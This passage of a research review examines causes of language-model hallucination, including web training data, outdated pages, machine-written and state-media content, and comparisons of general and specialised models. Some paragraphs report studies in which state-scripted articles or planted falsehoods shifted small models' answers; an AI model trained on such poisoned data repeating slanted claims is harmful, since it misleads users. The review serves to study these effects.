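Many developers add a classifier that scores pages for quality. For FineWeb-Edu, Llama 3 70B graded a sample of pages for educational value, and a classifier trained on those grades then selected 1.3 trillion tokens. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) found that merely rewriting a text in the style of Wikipedia raises its score from such a classifier. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) concludes that these classifiers work mainly by favouring pages that are unlike typical low-quality text. They could therefore also favour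 a careful hoax, since it doesn't resemble such text.

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), quality filters improved models' results in most categories of question answering by 1 to 6 per cent, even though they left less text to train on. Although the filters weren't designed to remove unreliable pages, they may well remove some, since spam is often both badly written and false.

Web training data contains too many pages to check by hand. The developers of the open model *Olmo 3* (2025) began with 104 web snapshots, and their filters cut the data by 84.6 per cent. Removing duplicates left 9.7 billion documents, which would take one person more than 18,000 years to check at one minute each.

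A language model could do some of the checking. *AutoData* (2026) includes a prompt for Gemini 3 Flash to list clear factual errors in training documents. Its instructions are to list only errors the model is confident about, and to skip statements that used to be true unless they are clearly wrong today. A checker with these instructions will catch a wrong date for the moon landing, but will probably miss errors about obscure people and will leave in many outdated statements.

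Zhang and colleagues support their statement about web collections by citing *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023), a paper about filtering and deduplication. Its main result is that web text alone can train better models than curated collections can, which makes it an odd source for the claim that web data makes models hallucinate.

### HALoGEN

In *HALOGEN*, Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025) made the most direct attempt to connect wrong answers with training text. They gave 14 models 10,923 prompts of nine kinds and collected about 150,000 outputs. Software split each output into small units, such as a single claim or the title of a reference, and checked each unit against a source suited to the task. For example, it looked up Python packages in the official package index and references in a database of academic papers. Three of the checks relied on a language model's judgement,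 which agreed with human labels 83 to 92 per cent of the time.

The first six rows of the table show the average share of hallucinated units in a response. The rows for the last three tasks show how often the model answered when it should have declined.

| Task | Prompts | GPT-4 | Llama 3 70B | OLMo 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python packages in programs | 1,085 | 4% | 6% | 6% |
| Summaries of news articles | 1,278 | 3% | 2% | 9% |
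| Simplified versions of a text | 1,000 | 5% | 8% | 14% |
| Biographies | 682 | 13% | 35% | 62% |
| Yes-or-no questions with a justification | 1,500 | 86% | 87% | 87% |
| Counting questions with a list | 1,014 | 63% | 69% | 87% |
| References in support of a false claim | 1,780 | 48% | 73% | 95% |
| Meetings between people who never overlapped | 1,500 | 0% | 0% | 66% |
| Lists with more items than exist | 1,084 | 39% | 55% | 43% |

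All three models made more errors in biographies, which they wrote from memory, than in summaries, where they had the article. This gives some support to the claim that factual errors are the more common type. The very high error rates on yes-or-no questions are weaker evidence, because the right answer was always the same in each set, for instance "yes" to whether a number is prime, so a model's habit of saying yes or no could matter more than its knowledge. RedPajama 3B, one of the weakest models in the test, had the lowest error rate on these questions, at 39 per cent.

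Ravichander and colleagues then searched large training collections for the facts behind some of the errors. They distinguish three types:

- **Type A:** the correct fact was in the training data, but the model still got it wrong.
- **Type B:** a false fact was in the training data, or a true one that the model took out of context.
- **Type C:** neither the correct fact nor the false one was there.

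An error can be both Type A and Type B. A collection may include accurate news reports that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii and claims from conspiracy sites that he was born in Kenya.

### Invented packages and senators' colleges

Invented software packages looked most like Type B. Ravichander and colleagues searched training text for the names of packages that eight models had made up. The share they found ranged from 38 per cent for OLMo (28 of 73) to 72 per cent for Llama 3 70B (21 of 29). Across the eight lists combined, they found 176 of 367, or about half.

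This is weaker evidence against web data than it sounds. The researchers read a sample of matching documents for each model and found that the name often belonged to something real, such as a file in somebody's own project, a function in another package, a package that has since been withdrawn, or part of a program in a different language. In these cases the pages were not false, but the model had used a real name in a setting where it did not work.

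Some of the packages counted as invented are real. Several models imported "rest_framework", which the package index lists as "djangorestframework". The import works once the user has installed that package, but the check compared the name in the program with the names in the index, so it counted correct code as a hallucination.

The errors about American senators were different. They came from prompts that asked whether any senator from a given state had attended a given college. The right answer was always no, but models often credited a real senator with the wrong college. Ravichander and colleagues examined 500 instances from Llama 2, Llama 3 and OLMo models and looked for the senators' real colleges in the training text. For the Llama models, a Wikipedia article in that text commonly gave the correct college. These are Type A errors, which can be explained without false pages.

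The researchers examined 100 hallucinations from each of three models about impossible meetings, such as one between Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt. The two names rarely appeared in the same document, so the models could hardly have copied the story. Most likely they were continuing the prompt, which referred to "the famous meeting".

The researchers also classified 100 hallucinated statements from the better models' summaries. In 83, the model had garbled information from the article, and in 17 it had added something from outside. Earlier counts, including RAGTruth, had found the reverse, with more unsupported additions than contradictions. The choice of models may partly explain the difference, since OLMo produced 11 of the 17 additions, and 46 per cent of a further sample of 50 OLMo hallucinations were additions. The researchers read ten relevant training documents for each addition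 that contained a checkable fact and found no support for any of these additions.

### What a match can and cannot show

Of these models, only OLMo has publicly available training data. For the Llama models the researchers searched C4, and for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 they searched OpenWebText, assuming that the real training data contained something similar. C4 is a poor substitute for software topics. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a single Common Crawl snapshot from April 2019, with filters that discard code. The real training data for Llama 3, released five years later, probably contains many package names that C4 lacks, as well as more correct facts, so both Type A and Type B errors may be more common than the searches found.

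A match also doesn't show that the model learned its answer from the matching page. One of the invented packages was "my_class", a name that a model could easily produce without having read it anywhere in particular. Conversely, a corpus can imply a fact without stating it in words that a search would find. Ravichander and colleagues acknowledge both points and call for experiments that add or remove particular documents.

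The criteria also differed between tasks. For the senators, a Type B error required a document that supported the wrong college, while for the meetings, both names only had to occur in one document. Adding up the types across tasks would therefore not show what percentage of hallucinations comes from false training data.

The models studied are also old now. Newer ones make fewer mistakes about well-documented people, so the mix of hallucination types has probably changed. Most leading developers do not publish the training data needed for a new search.

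### Old pages and the effective cutoff

Outdated answers, unlike invented ones, can come from pages that were accurate when written but wrong by the time a model learned from them. A model that repeats such a page is not hallucinating under the HalluLens definition, but the user still gets a wrong answer.

Cheng and colleagues tested how up to date language models' knowledge is. They collected monthly versions of 5,000 of the most edited Wikipedia articles, from April 2016 to April 2023, and measured how well each model predicted the opening of every version. The month whose versions a model predicts best is its "effective cutoff" for Wikipedia, which may differ from the cutoff its developer states.

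| Models | Newest relevant training data | Effective cutoff for Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, GPT-J, GPT-Neo | Wikipedia copy from March 2020 | March 2020 |
| FalconRW | Web pages up to February 2023, without wikipedia.org | About January 2020 |
| RedPajama | Wikipedia copy from March 2023 | Mid-2019 |

RedPajama's training data included a full copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, yet the model matched articles from almost four years earlier. Cheng and colleagues found that more than 80 per cent of the Wikipedia documents in the data were versions from before 2023. The older versions came from the web pages in the data, because other sites copy Wikipedia articles and never update them. A 2023 snapshot of the web contained versions going back to 2016.

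Deduplication should have removed most of these copies, but it missed many, including some pairs that differed only in spacing or citation numbers. FalconRW's developers had excluded wikipedia.org, but the model still learned old versions of its articles from other sites.

Removing duplicates can even make a model's knowledge older. The Pile, the dataset used to train the Pythia models, deliberately includes three copies of Wikipedia from March 2020. A second set of Pythia models, trained on the Pile without the duplicates, had an earlier effective cutoff because the extra copies no longer outweighed the older ones.

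When Cheng and colleagues ran the same kind of test on *New York Times* articles, they got a different result. The models' predictions became worse in early 2020, when their web data ended. News articles aren't revised, so the data contains no older versions of them. *LLMLagBench* (2025) shows a similar pattern for a later model, Grok-4, which did well on questions about events from the start of 2021 until late 2024. On later events, its scores fell and it began declining to answer. A model can therefore answer questions about a recent election correctly and still have learned an old version of the article about the office that the winner now holds.

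This test measures how well a model predicts a text, which is not quite the same as measuring which answer it gives. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, and developers have since changed some of their methods. Olmo 3's developers, for instance, keep the most recently crawled copy from each group of duplicates. That helps when a site has updated its page, but the crawl date doesn't show how old the text is, so an outdated copy on another site is kept if the crawler visited it last.

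FineWeb, by contrast, removes duplicates only within each snapshot. "The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM" notes that successive snapshots overlap heavily because the crawler returns to pages that have not changed. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) extracted 118 million articles by state-run and public broadcasters and newspapers from FineWeb and its multilingual companion. Removing duplicates across snapshots would have left only 58 million.

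### A post that changes hands

This can produce a wrong answer even when no page is false. In an invented example, Ruth Calder directs a museum from January 2016 to December 2023, and Tomás Vidal succeeds her in January 2024. Every year, 50 new web pages name the current director, and all stay online. A developer uses one snapshot from the end of each year from 2016 to 2024 and states a cutoff of December 2024.

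| Treatment of duplicates | Pages naming Calder | Pages naming Vidal | Vidal's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed within each snapshot only | 2,200 | 50 | 2% |
| Removed across all snapshots | 400 | 50 | 11% |
| Removed across all snapshots, and 100 old pages now name Vidal | 300 | 150 | 33% |

In the first row, a page from 2016 is in all nine snapshots, while a page from 2024 is in only one. The pages from Calder's eight years therefore count for 44 times as much as those from Vidal's first year. In the second row, each page counts once, but Vidal's pages would not equal Calder's in number until the end of 2031. The last row assumes that the museum and some directories have corrected their pages and that the developer keeps only the newest version of each. Even then, two thirds of the pages name the wrong person.

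A model that followed these proportions would name Calder 98, 89 or 67 per cent of the time. Real models can do better, partly because many of the old pages are dated and some of their statements, such as "Calder, who became director in 2016", are still true. A page about Vidal's appointment may also say that Calder has left. If the prompt gives today's date, a model may give more weight to the most recent statement it has learned. But many web pages have no date, and text-extraction software can drop a date in the corner of a page.

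*TiC-LM* (2025) tested continued training with 114 Common Crawl snapshots, given to models one at a time. Models that trained only on new data forgot much of what they had learned from the old, so developers have to keep mixing in old pages, some of which will name Calder. Retrieval solves the problem more directly, provided that the search finds the museum's current page and the model bases its answer on it.

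### Machine-written pages

A growing share of web pages also contains text written by language models. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots between January 2019 and August 2026. They estimate that AI had generated or edited text on about 24 per cent of pages in the latest snapshot. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year until early 2025 and has risen by 8.1 points a year since then.

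Programs that detect AI text make mistakes, so Visokay and colleagues used two of them and corrected for their error rates. They estimated these rates partly from pages published before 2022, almost none of which can contain AI text, so nearly every page flagged must be a false positive. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center report, Chavda and colleagues (2026) used one of the same detectors without this correction and found significant signs of AI authorship on 10 per cent of 10,000 English pages from July 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *Pew says 10% of the web now shows signs of AI authorship* that the share was above a third among pages published since the launch of ChatGPT. The gap between 10 and 24 per cent is large for two studies of the same archive. Some of it may arise because Visokay and colleagues also left out pages with little text and counted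 lighter editing by AI.

AI-generated text is most common on sites that few others link to. It appeared on 27.5 per cent of pages in the least-linked group, which includes small businesses and personal sites, and on 11.6 per cent in the most-linked group. A developer who favours well-linked sites will therefore collect less of it, but still a good deal.

These figures do not show that the web has become less accurate, because neither study checked whether the pages were true. An AI-edited page can be correct, as when a shop owner uses a chatbot to tidy up a list of opening hours. Neither study trained a model on the pages either. Models may learn one another's inventions. If a chatbot makes up a battle and a hundred small sites print the story, it could appear a hundred times in the next model's training data. Machine-written text is also usually fluent, and quality classifiers favour an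 encyclopaedic style, so such pages may pass the filters more readily than a clumsy but accurate page by a local historian. Measuring how often this happens would require fact-checking a sample of machine-written pages that have passed the filters.

### State media and coordinated sites

Governments publish large amounts of free text, and some of it is propaganda. Li and colleagues found that state media made up 0.19 per cent of FineWeb's English pages in 2025. The share was far higher in languages with little other text online, at 7.8 per cent for Belarusian and 17.8 per cent for Uyghur.

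State media includes the BBC, whose editors are independent of the government. But the share of English state-media pages from government-controlled outlets rose from 39 per cent in 2013 to 93 per cent in 2025. Most of the recent jump happened because independent outlets blocked the crawlers, while the controlled outlets' pages changed much less. The figures also depend on how one classifies Voice of America and its sister stations, which moved to the "controlled" group in 2025. Under the 2022 classification, the share rose from 33 to 82 per cent.

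Some developers respond by filtering their training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes removing Russian-language pages on certain topics, on the grounds that Russian law has suppressed other views on those topics. This filter selects pages by language and topic, so it will remove some accurate pages and keep some false ones.

The Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin sites that publish in great volume, has caused the most alarm. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Atlantic Council's research group DFRLab, reports that Common Crawl had about 40,000 of the network's English pages by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. These pages are still a tiny fraction of the archive, which adds billions of pages a month. DFRLab writes that such a concentration will "almost certainly" skew future models. It could not test this because the training data for the large model it used, Llama 3.1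 405B, ended in December 2023, before most of the pages existed.

DFRLab could test older material. Common Crawl had saved an article by the Russian broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine at least 17 times in 2023. When the researchers gave the base model the article's first sentence, it reproduced the rest almost word for word. They could not get the same result with "Reliable Russian News", a site from another Russian campaign, even though Common Crawl had nearly 10,000 of its pages. Common Crawl saved most pages from a Chinese network without their text, because the pages load it with a script that the crawler does not run.

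So being in Common Crawl does not mean that a text reaches a model's weights, and reaching the weights does not mean that the model will assert it. A base model that continues an RT article from its first sentence is doing what it learned to do. An assistant that someone asks about the laboratories may well answer that the story is false, since its training data also includes articles that debunk it. (Chatbots that repeat a false claim after finding it in a live search are a separate matter, which *LLMs grooming or data voids?* investigates.)

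Quality filters do not reliably stop this material. In *The Digital Poisoners*, a personal blog post, Brandizzi searched the training collection Nemotron for non-English pages from 306 domains that he associated with the Pravda network. He found 30 such pages per million documents in the part labelled high-quality and 2 per million in the part labelled low-quality. His list may have included some legitimate journalism, because about two thirds of the pages he found in Common Crawl were in Ukrainian or Slovak, and Ukraine and Slovakia both have established newspapers called Pravda. He estimated that only 2.68 per cent of the pages were clear propaganda.

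### From presence to effect

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that such text changes a model's answers. The researchers first looked for Chinese state-coordinated text, meaning newspaper articles that follow a government script and articles from an official news app. In the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training collection, 1.64 per cent of documents shared long passages with these articles, 41 times as many as came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention particular leaders or political institutions, the share was as high as 24 per cent. Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so blocking those sites would leave most of the text in the collection.

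They then gave commercial models the first half of distinctive 20-word phrases from this material. GPT and Claude models completed between 3 and almost 10 per cent of the phrases correctly, which suggests that the text was in their training data.

Waight and colleagues trained Llama 2 13B further on one of three sets of Chinese documents: scripted articles, other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, or a random sample of CulturaX. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers about China were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80 per cent of the time. The other two sets had a weaker effect in the same direction. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, the model answered no and described China as a democratic country.

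This experiment establishes cause and effect for one model, because only the extra documents differed. The effect may be smaller in a commercial model, because Llama 2 had previously been trained on little Chinese text that could offset the new articles. For commercial models, the researchers could only compare answers in different languages. Human raters judged GPT-3.5's answers about China to be more favourable in Chinese than in English 75 per cent of the time. This fits the theory, but other Chinese text might have caused the difference, and Waight and colleagues accept that none of their six studies is decisive on its own.

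They also measured how favourable the answers were, not whether they were hallucinated. The raters chose the more favourable answer without checking either against the facts, and that answer could also be the more accurate one. The study is good evidence that repeated, consistent text in the training data can shift a model's political answers, but it offers little evidence about how often models get names and dates wrong.

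### How much error web data explains

No study has measured the share of a model's factual errors that comes from bad web text. *PretrainRL* (2026) goes furthest in playing down its role, arguing that the deeper cause is how pretraining handles an uneven mixture of very common and rare facts, rather than "noisy or polluted data". HALoGEN's results on senators and the deletion experiment by Kandpal and colleagues both fit that view. But the Chinese experiment shows that slanted pages can also change a model's answers.

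False or outdated text probably matters most where there is little accurate text to outweigh it. Most facts about France are on thousands of pages, so one page with the wrong capital will make no difference, but a minor official in a country whose language has few websites may appear only in state media. When a fact changes, pages that used to be right outnumber those that are right now, so the claim that web data causes errors is best supported for outdated answers.

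A proper test would train the same model on three corpora: ordinary web text, the same text with its false statements removed, and the same text with those statements corrected. Removing the false statements might barely help, because a model that has seen no birthday for a person will still guess one if it has not learned to abstain. Correction looks more promising. In *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026), researchers planted falsehoods in several small models. The falsehoods survived further training on text that left them out, but training on the true statements suppressed them.

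## Comparisons of general-purpose and specialised models

There are at least three ways to specialise a system, so the claim that general-purpose models hallucinate more than specialised ones covers three comparisons:

- A task-specific model does one job. SMaLL100, for example, only translates.
- A domain-specialised model is a general model that developers have trained further on one field. MedGemma is a version of Google's Gemma with extra medical training.
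- A retrieval tool for one field searches a specialised library and passes what it finds to a general model. Many legal research assistants work this way, and the model inside may be the same one that answers questions in a chat assistant.

If an AI legal research assistant makes fewer errors than a plain chatbot, the reason may be the documents it can search rather than any difference between the models. A fair comparison uses models of similar size and gives them the same questions, the same documents and the same freedom to decline to answer, but few studies do all of this.

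### Arguments for and against generality as a cause

People ask general assistants open questions, which leave more room for invention than translating a sentence does. *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* suggests that this may be why hallucinations are much rarer in translation than in summarisation or question answering. Zhang and colleagues point out that open questions also tend to have no fixed reference text, which makes errors harder to find and remove.

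A general model must also fit many fields into one set of weights. Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments showed that facts nobody asks about can leave a model less room to store useful ones. A tool for checking drug doses can reject questions on other subjects, but a general assistant has no obvious reason to decline a question, and most accuracy tests reward it for guessing.

Open-ended questions and missing reference texts would make the task harder for any model, including a medical model asked to write a biography. Generality itself is more likely to cause errors through limited storage and the pressure to answer, because a developer could reduce both by narrowing what the model does.

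General-purpose models are usually larger than specialised ones and learn from far more text, so they should know more and be better at following a document. Narrow training can also do harm. *HIVMedQA* (2025), a benchmark on HIV care, suggests that models fine-tuned on medical papers or clinical notes may lose some of the broad language ability needed for ambiguous cases. According to *Hallucination in Medical Imaging AI* (2026), such models also develop strong expectations about what an answer in their field looks like, while broader training leaves a model better at judging when it is unsure. Gekhman and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts damages recall of familiar ones.

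Some of these advantages come from size rather than generality, so if a small medical model makes more errors than a frontier model, its medical training may not be the cause.

### Translation

The main comparison with dedicated translation systems is *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (2023), which tested ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, against SMaLL100 and three sizes of a translation model called M2M. The study translated English sentences into 31 languages and kept those that all five models handled well. It then added misspellings, wrong capitals and other small faults to the sentences, and counted how many translations became drastically worse.

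The table shows average hallucination rates, with languages grouped by how much translated text exists for training.

| Model | Little text | Moderate amount | Plenty of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.059% | 0.183% | 0% |
| M2M, 418 million parameters | 0.261% | 0.140% | 0% |
| M2M, 1.2 billion | 0.083% | 0.035% | 0% |
| M2M, 12 billion | 0.296% | 0.017% | 0% |
| SMaLL100, 330 million | 0.213% | 0.009% | 0.017% |

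ChatGPT had the lowest rate for the languages with the least text and the highest for the middle group. All the rates are tiny, and some are probably based on only a few sentences.

The kinds of failure differed more clearly. The dedicated models often repeated characters over and over, which ChatGPT never did in this test. ChatGPT instead answered in the wrong language, added extra text or failed to translate at all. In one case it replied that there was no way to translate an English sentence into Vietnamese. Most of its hallucinations disappeared when the researchers ran the model again.

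The test used only sentences that every model could already translate, so it is a poor measure of ordinary errors. The researchers also looked for hallucinations in unaltered text, but they had to leave out ChatGPT because their detector needed access to a model's internal workings. The three M2M models hallucinated on average in 11 to 15 per cent of translations between English and the languages with the least text, compared with 2.4 per cent for SMaLL100, the smallest model. SMaLL100 had learned from equal amounts of text for each language pair, and its design may also make it rely more on the source sentence. Factors other than size therefore affect how often models hallucinate, even among models that do the same job.

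### Summarisation

Pu, Gao and Wan (2023), in *Summarization is (Almost) Dead*, compared three general models (GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) with smaller models fine-tuned for summarisation. They used 50 new texts for each of five tasks, which included summarising news, dialogue and computer code. Annotators preferred the general models' summaries in every task. According to the abstract, these summaries were also more factually consistent and had fewer extrinsic hallucinations.

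Pu and colleagues counted 43 hallucinations in GPT-4's summaries and 151 in human-written ones. They did not count hallucinations in the fine-tuned models' summaries, so their results do not show whether the general models hallucinated less than the fine-tuned ones. The annotators' preferences do not show this either, because they concern overall quality. The fine-tuned models tended to write summaries of a fixed length and to miss topics, so annotators had good reasons to mark them down even when every sentence was accurate.

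*Consistency Evaluation of News Article Summaries* (2025) compares hallucination rates using an automatic question-and-answer test. Three general models (Mistral-7B, Llama3-8B and Falcon-40B) hallucinated more than the fine-tuned summarisers. GPT-3.5-Turbo may have hallucinated least, though the paper warns that the evaluator could be biased in its favour. These results give some support to the claim that general-purpose models hallucinate more than specialised ones, but the comparison depends on which general model is chosen. The models' overall consistency scores were also close, at roughly 80 per cent.

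General models may also make errors that are harder to spot. *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization* (2024) introduces the category "circumstantial inference" for statements that seem plausible from a conversation but have no direct support in it. For instance, a summary might describe two people as colleagues because they discuss a meeting. An annotator reading quickly could easily accept this.

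In the more recent *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026), people rated summaries by human writers and by five models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The human summaries scored higher for faithfulness, while GPT-5.4 and Claude scored higher for coherence. The human summaries also scored higher when automatic tools checked individual claims against outside sources.

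*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* argues that earlier studies treated anything missing from the source as a hallucination, which counts against human writers who add accurate background. In Pu and colleagues' data, 62 per cent of the human writers' hallucinations were additions, against 40 per cent of GPT-4's. The same problem could affect comparisons between general-purpose and task-specific models, because many task-specific models learn from human summaries. Maynez and colleagues' systems, for example, had learned from journalists to add outside content. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* did not test any task-specific models, so it can't show whether current general-purpose models hallucinate more than task-specific ones.

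### Medical models

In the largest reported gap between general and specialised models, the general models hallucinated less. *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) compared seven general models with four medical ones. The median share of answers without hallucinations was 76.6 per cent for the general models and 51.3 per cent for the medical models. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 87.6 per cent, while MedGemma's results ranged from 28.6 to 61.9 per cent.

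The comparison used Med-HALT, a benchmark with two kinds of test. The reasoning tests include questions where every option is wrong and questions that make no sense. In one memory test, the model must give a paper's title from only its number in PubMed, a database of medical research. A doctor would look up the title, and a model can learn a lot of medicine without memorising which number belongs to which paper.

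The comparison was also uneven. In the first version of the study, the medical models were PMC-LLaMA, AlpaCare-13B and MedAlpaca-13B, all based on Meta's early LLaMA models. The general-purpose models included o1-preview and Gemini 2.0, which were trained with newer methods and were almost certainly much larger. The scoring formula gave one point for a correct answer and deducted a quarter of a point for anything else. An answer of "I don't know" was therefore penalised as much as an invented one, unless the question called for a refusal.

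*Hallucination in Medical Imaging AI* reports that the medical models scored 88.7 per cent on general performance and the general models 85.2, a difference that was not statistically significant. It contrasts this with the gap in hallucinations and suggests that the medical models' problem is specific to hallucination. This would fit the argument about narrow training, but it is weak evidence because the comparison does not separate the effect of medical training from the effects of the models' age and size.

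Comparing a medical model with the general model it came from is a better way to isolate the effect of medical training. *CareMedEval dataset* (2025) does this with multiple-choice questions about scientific articles, giving the models the full text. Its statistical test uses only the questions that one model in a pair got right and the other got wrong. Of the pairs tested, only II-Medical-8B and Qwen3-8B differed significantly, so extra medical training made little difference in most cases. But the comparison measured accuracy rather than hallucination, and a model can choose a wrong option without making anything up.

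Two other benchmarks also measure quality rather than hallucination. In *HIVMedQA*, most medical models did no better than general ones, although MedGemma often came second. Larger models did not consistently beat smaller ones either, so size can't explain all the differences. *LiveMedBench* (2026) tested 38 models, and GPT-5.2 led with 39.2 per cent, well ahead of the best medical model. MedGemma 27B scored 5.9 per cent, close to Gemini 2.5 Flash at 6.4, which the paper treats as evidence that medical tuning helps small models. But Qwen3-14B, a general model about half MedGemma's size, scored 15.4 per cent.

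### Clinical assistants

Doctors are more likely to use a finished product than a medical model on its own, and two recent studies of such products reached opposite conclusions. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) found that general models did better. According to TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*, the version in *Nature Medicine* tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 against two clinical assistants, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI.

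EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reports that Gemini scored 97.4 per cent on questions from the US medical licensing exam, compared with 89.6 for OpenEvidence and 88.4 for UpToDate. On open-ended medical conversations, the general models scored between 77 and 88 per cent and the clinical tools between 61 and 63. The general models also did better on questions from practising physicians. On those questions, the clinical tools did about as well as Google's automatic AI summaries, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *General-purpose large language models outperform specialized clinical AI tools on medical benchmarks* (2026).

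In the journal's *Peer Review File*, one reviewer of the first version accepted that frontier models might well score highly on standard benchmarks but saw "fundamental flaws" in the study's design and conclusions.

Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, got the opposite result. They took 620 questions that physicians had asked OpenEvidence and collected answers from OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All three general-purpose models could search the web. Physicians in the relevant specialty then compared pairs of answers without knowing which system had written them.

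Feng and colleagues scored each system by subtracting the percentage of comparisons it lost from the percentage it won. On accuracy, OpenEvidence scored +24.7, Claude −1.5, Gemini −2.1 and GPT-5.5 −21.1. Many comparisons were ties. For example, OpenEvidence won 45 per cent of its comparisons with GPT-5.5 and lost about 15 per cent, and the physicians judged the rest about equal.

Answer length probably affected the ratings. GPT-5.5 gave the shorter answer in 83 per cent of its comparisons, and every system had a positive accuracy score when it gave the longer one. A short answer has fewer places for errors, but it may look less accurate beside a fuller one. The physicians spent a median of about two minutes on each comparison, which left little time to check a detailed answer.

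OpenEvidence also ran the survey, although outside researchers agreed on the plan and analysed the data. It emailed 12,000 physicians, and 149 completed the evaluation. About half of these had OpenEvidence accounts, but those without accounts also rated OpenEvidence highest for accuracy.

Feng and colleagues suggest several reasons for the conflict between the two studies. Vishwanath and colleagues took their physicians' questions from a hospital version of ChatGPT and had 12 graders from a single institution score each answer separately. Doctors may well send different questions to different tools, and in each study the type of system that performed better was the type whose users had supplied the questions.

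That can't be the whole explanation, because both studies also used questions from HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark. The general models did better when Vishwanath and colleagues graded the answers with fixed criteria, but the physicians in Feng and colleagues' study preferred OpenEvidence's answers, though by a smaller margin than on questions from its own users. The grading method evidently matters a good deal, although the two studies also tested different versions of some models.

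Neither study settles which kind of system hallucinates more. A physician can prefer one answer as more accurate whether both answers contain made-up information or neither does. Spichak, a correspondent for the medical publisher JMIR, adds that there are few independent evaluations of these tools and little real-world data on whether they help patients.

### Legal research tools

Companies that sell legal research tools have advertised them as avoiding hallucinations because the tools retrieve real cases. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested this claim in *Hallucination-Free?* by putting 202 questions, which they had publicly registered in advance, to three commercial tools and GPT-4. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it, and as incomplete if it was a refusal, missed the point or gave no citations for its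 main claims.

The last column of the table leaves out incomplete answers and shows what share of the rest were hallucinated.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, excluding incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4. But Ask Practical Law AI had a low rate mainly because it often failed to give a complete answer. When the Westlaw and Practical Law tools answered directly, their answers were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's.

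GPT-4 was also at a disadvantage because it had no access to a legal library and was told not to hedge unless absolutely necessary. Magesh and colleagues gave this instruction to get answers they could compare with those of the legal tools, but it discourages a model from expressing doubt. The Westlaw tool appears to run on GPT-4, so its lower hallucination rate is better evidence for the value of retrieval than for the value of a specialised model.

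The legal tools made serious mistakes even when they had the right documents. The Westlaw tool stated that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed a decision of the US Supreme Court on a question of federal law, which a state court can't do. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, it returned a real case by a different judge.

*Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites the legal tools' rates of 17 to 33 per cent alongside a rate of at least 58 per cent for general models. The figure for general models comes from an earlier study with different questions, so the gap does not measure the benefit of a legal tool. General models have also changed since then. Over eight generations of ChatGPT models, the rate of hallucinated citations did not fall consistently, and GPT-5.1 invented citations more often than the best GPT-4o release from mid-2024.

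A newer study, *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026), shows how much results can vary between general models that all have legal retrieval. It combined four models with two search methods, BM25 (which matches keywords) and E5 (which matches passages by meaning). The questions concerned the EU's data protection law (GDPR) and Luxembourg's civil code. The table shows the percentage of answers with at least one claim that the evidence contradicted or did not support.

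| Model | GDPR, keywords | GDPR, meaning | Civil code, keywords | Civil code, meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1% | 36.2% | 8.3% | 22.0% |
| GPT-4 | 30.9% | 20.1% | 15.5% | 9.5% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 20.1% | 21.5% | 41.1% | 13.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.5% | 48.3% | 45.8% | 32.1% |

With keyword search, the results partly support the argument that stronger general models follow their sources better. GPT-5 made the most claims per answer but hallucinated under 2 per cent of them on either body of law, while Llama hallucinated 18 per cent of its claims on the civil code. With the other search method, however, GPT-5 hallucinated in more answers than GPT-4 or Mixtral did. Knowing which model a legal tool uses is therefore not enough to predict how often it will hallucinate.

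Das and colleagues did not test a model with special legal training, and they tested all four models only with retrieval. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) also lacks a comparison group. It reports that experienced public defenders put 100 queries to NotebookLM, a general retrieval application with access to some relevant briefs, and that 66 per cent of the outputs had problems. The problems included missed legal nuances as well as hallucinations, so the figure is not a hallucination rate.

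### Questions a narrow model never gets

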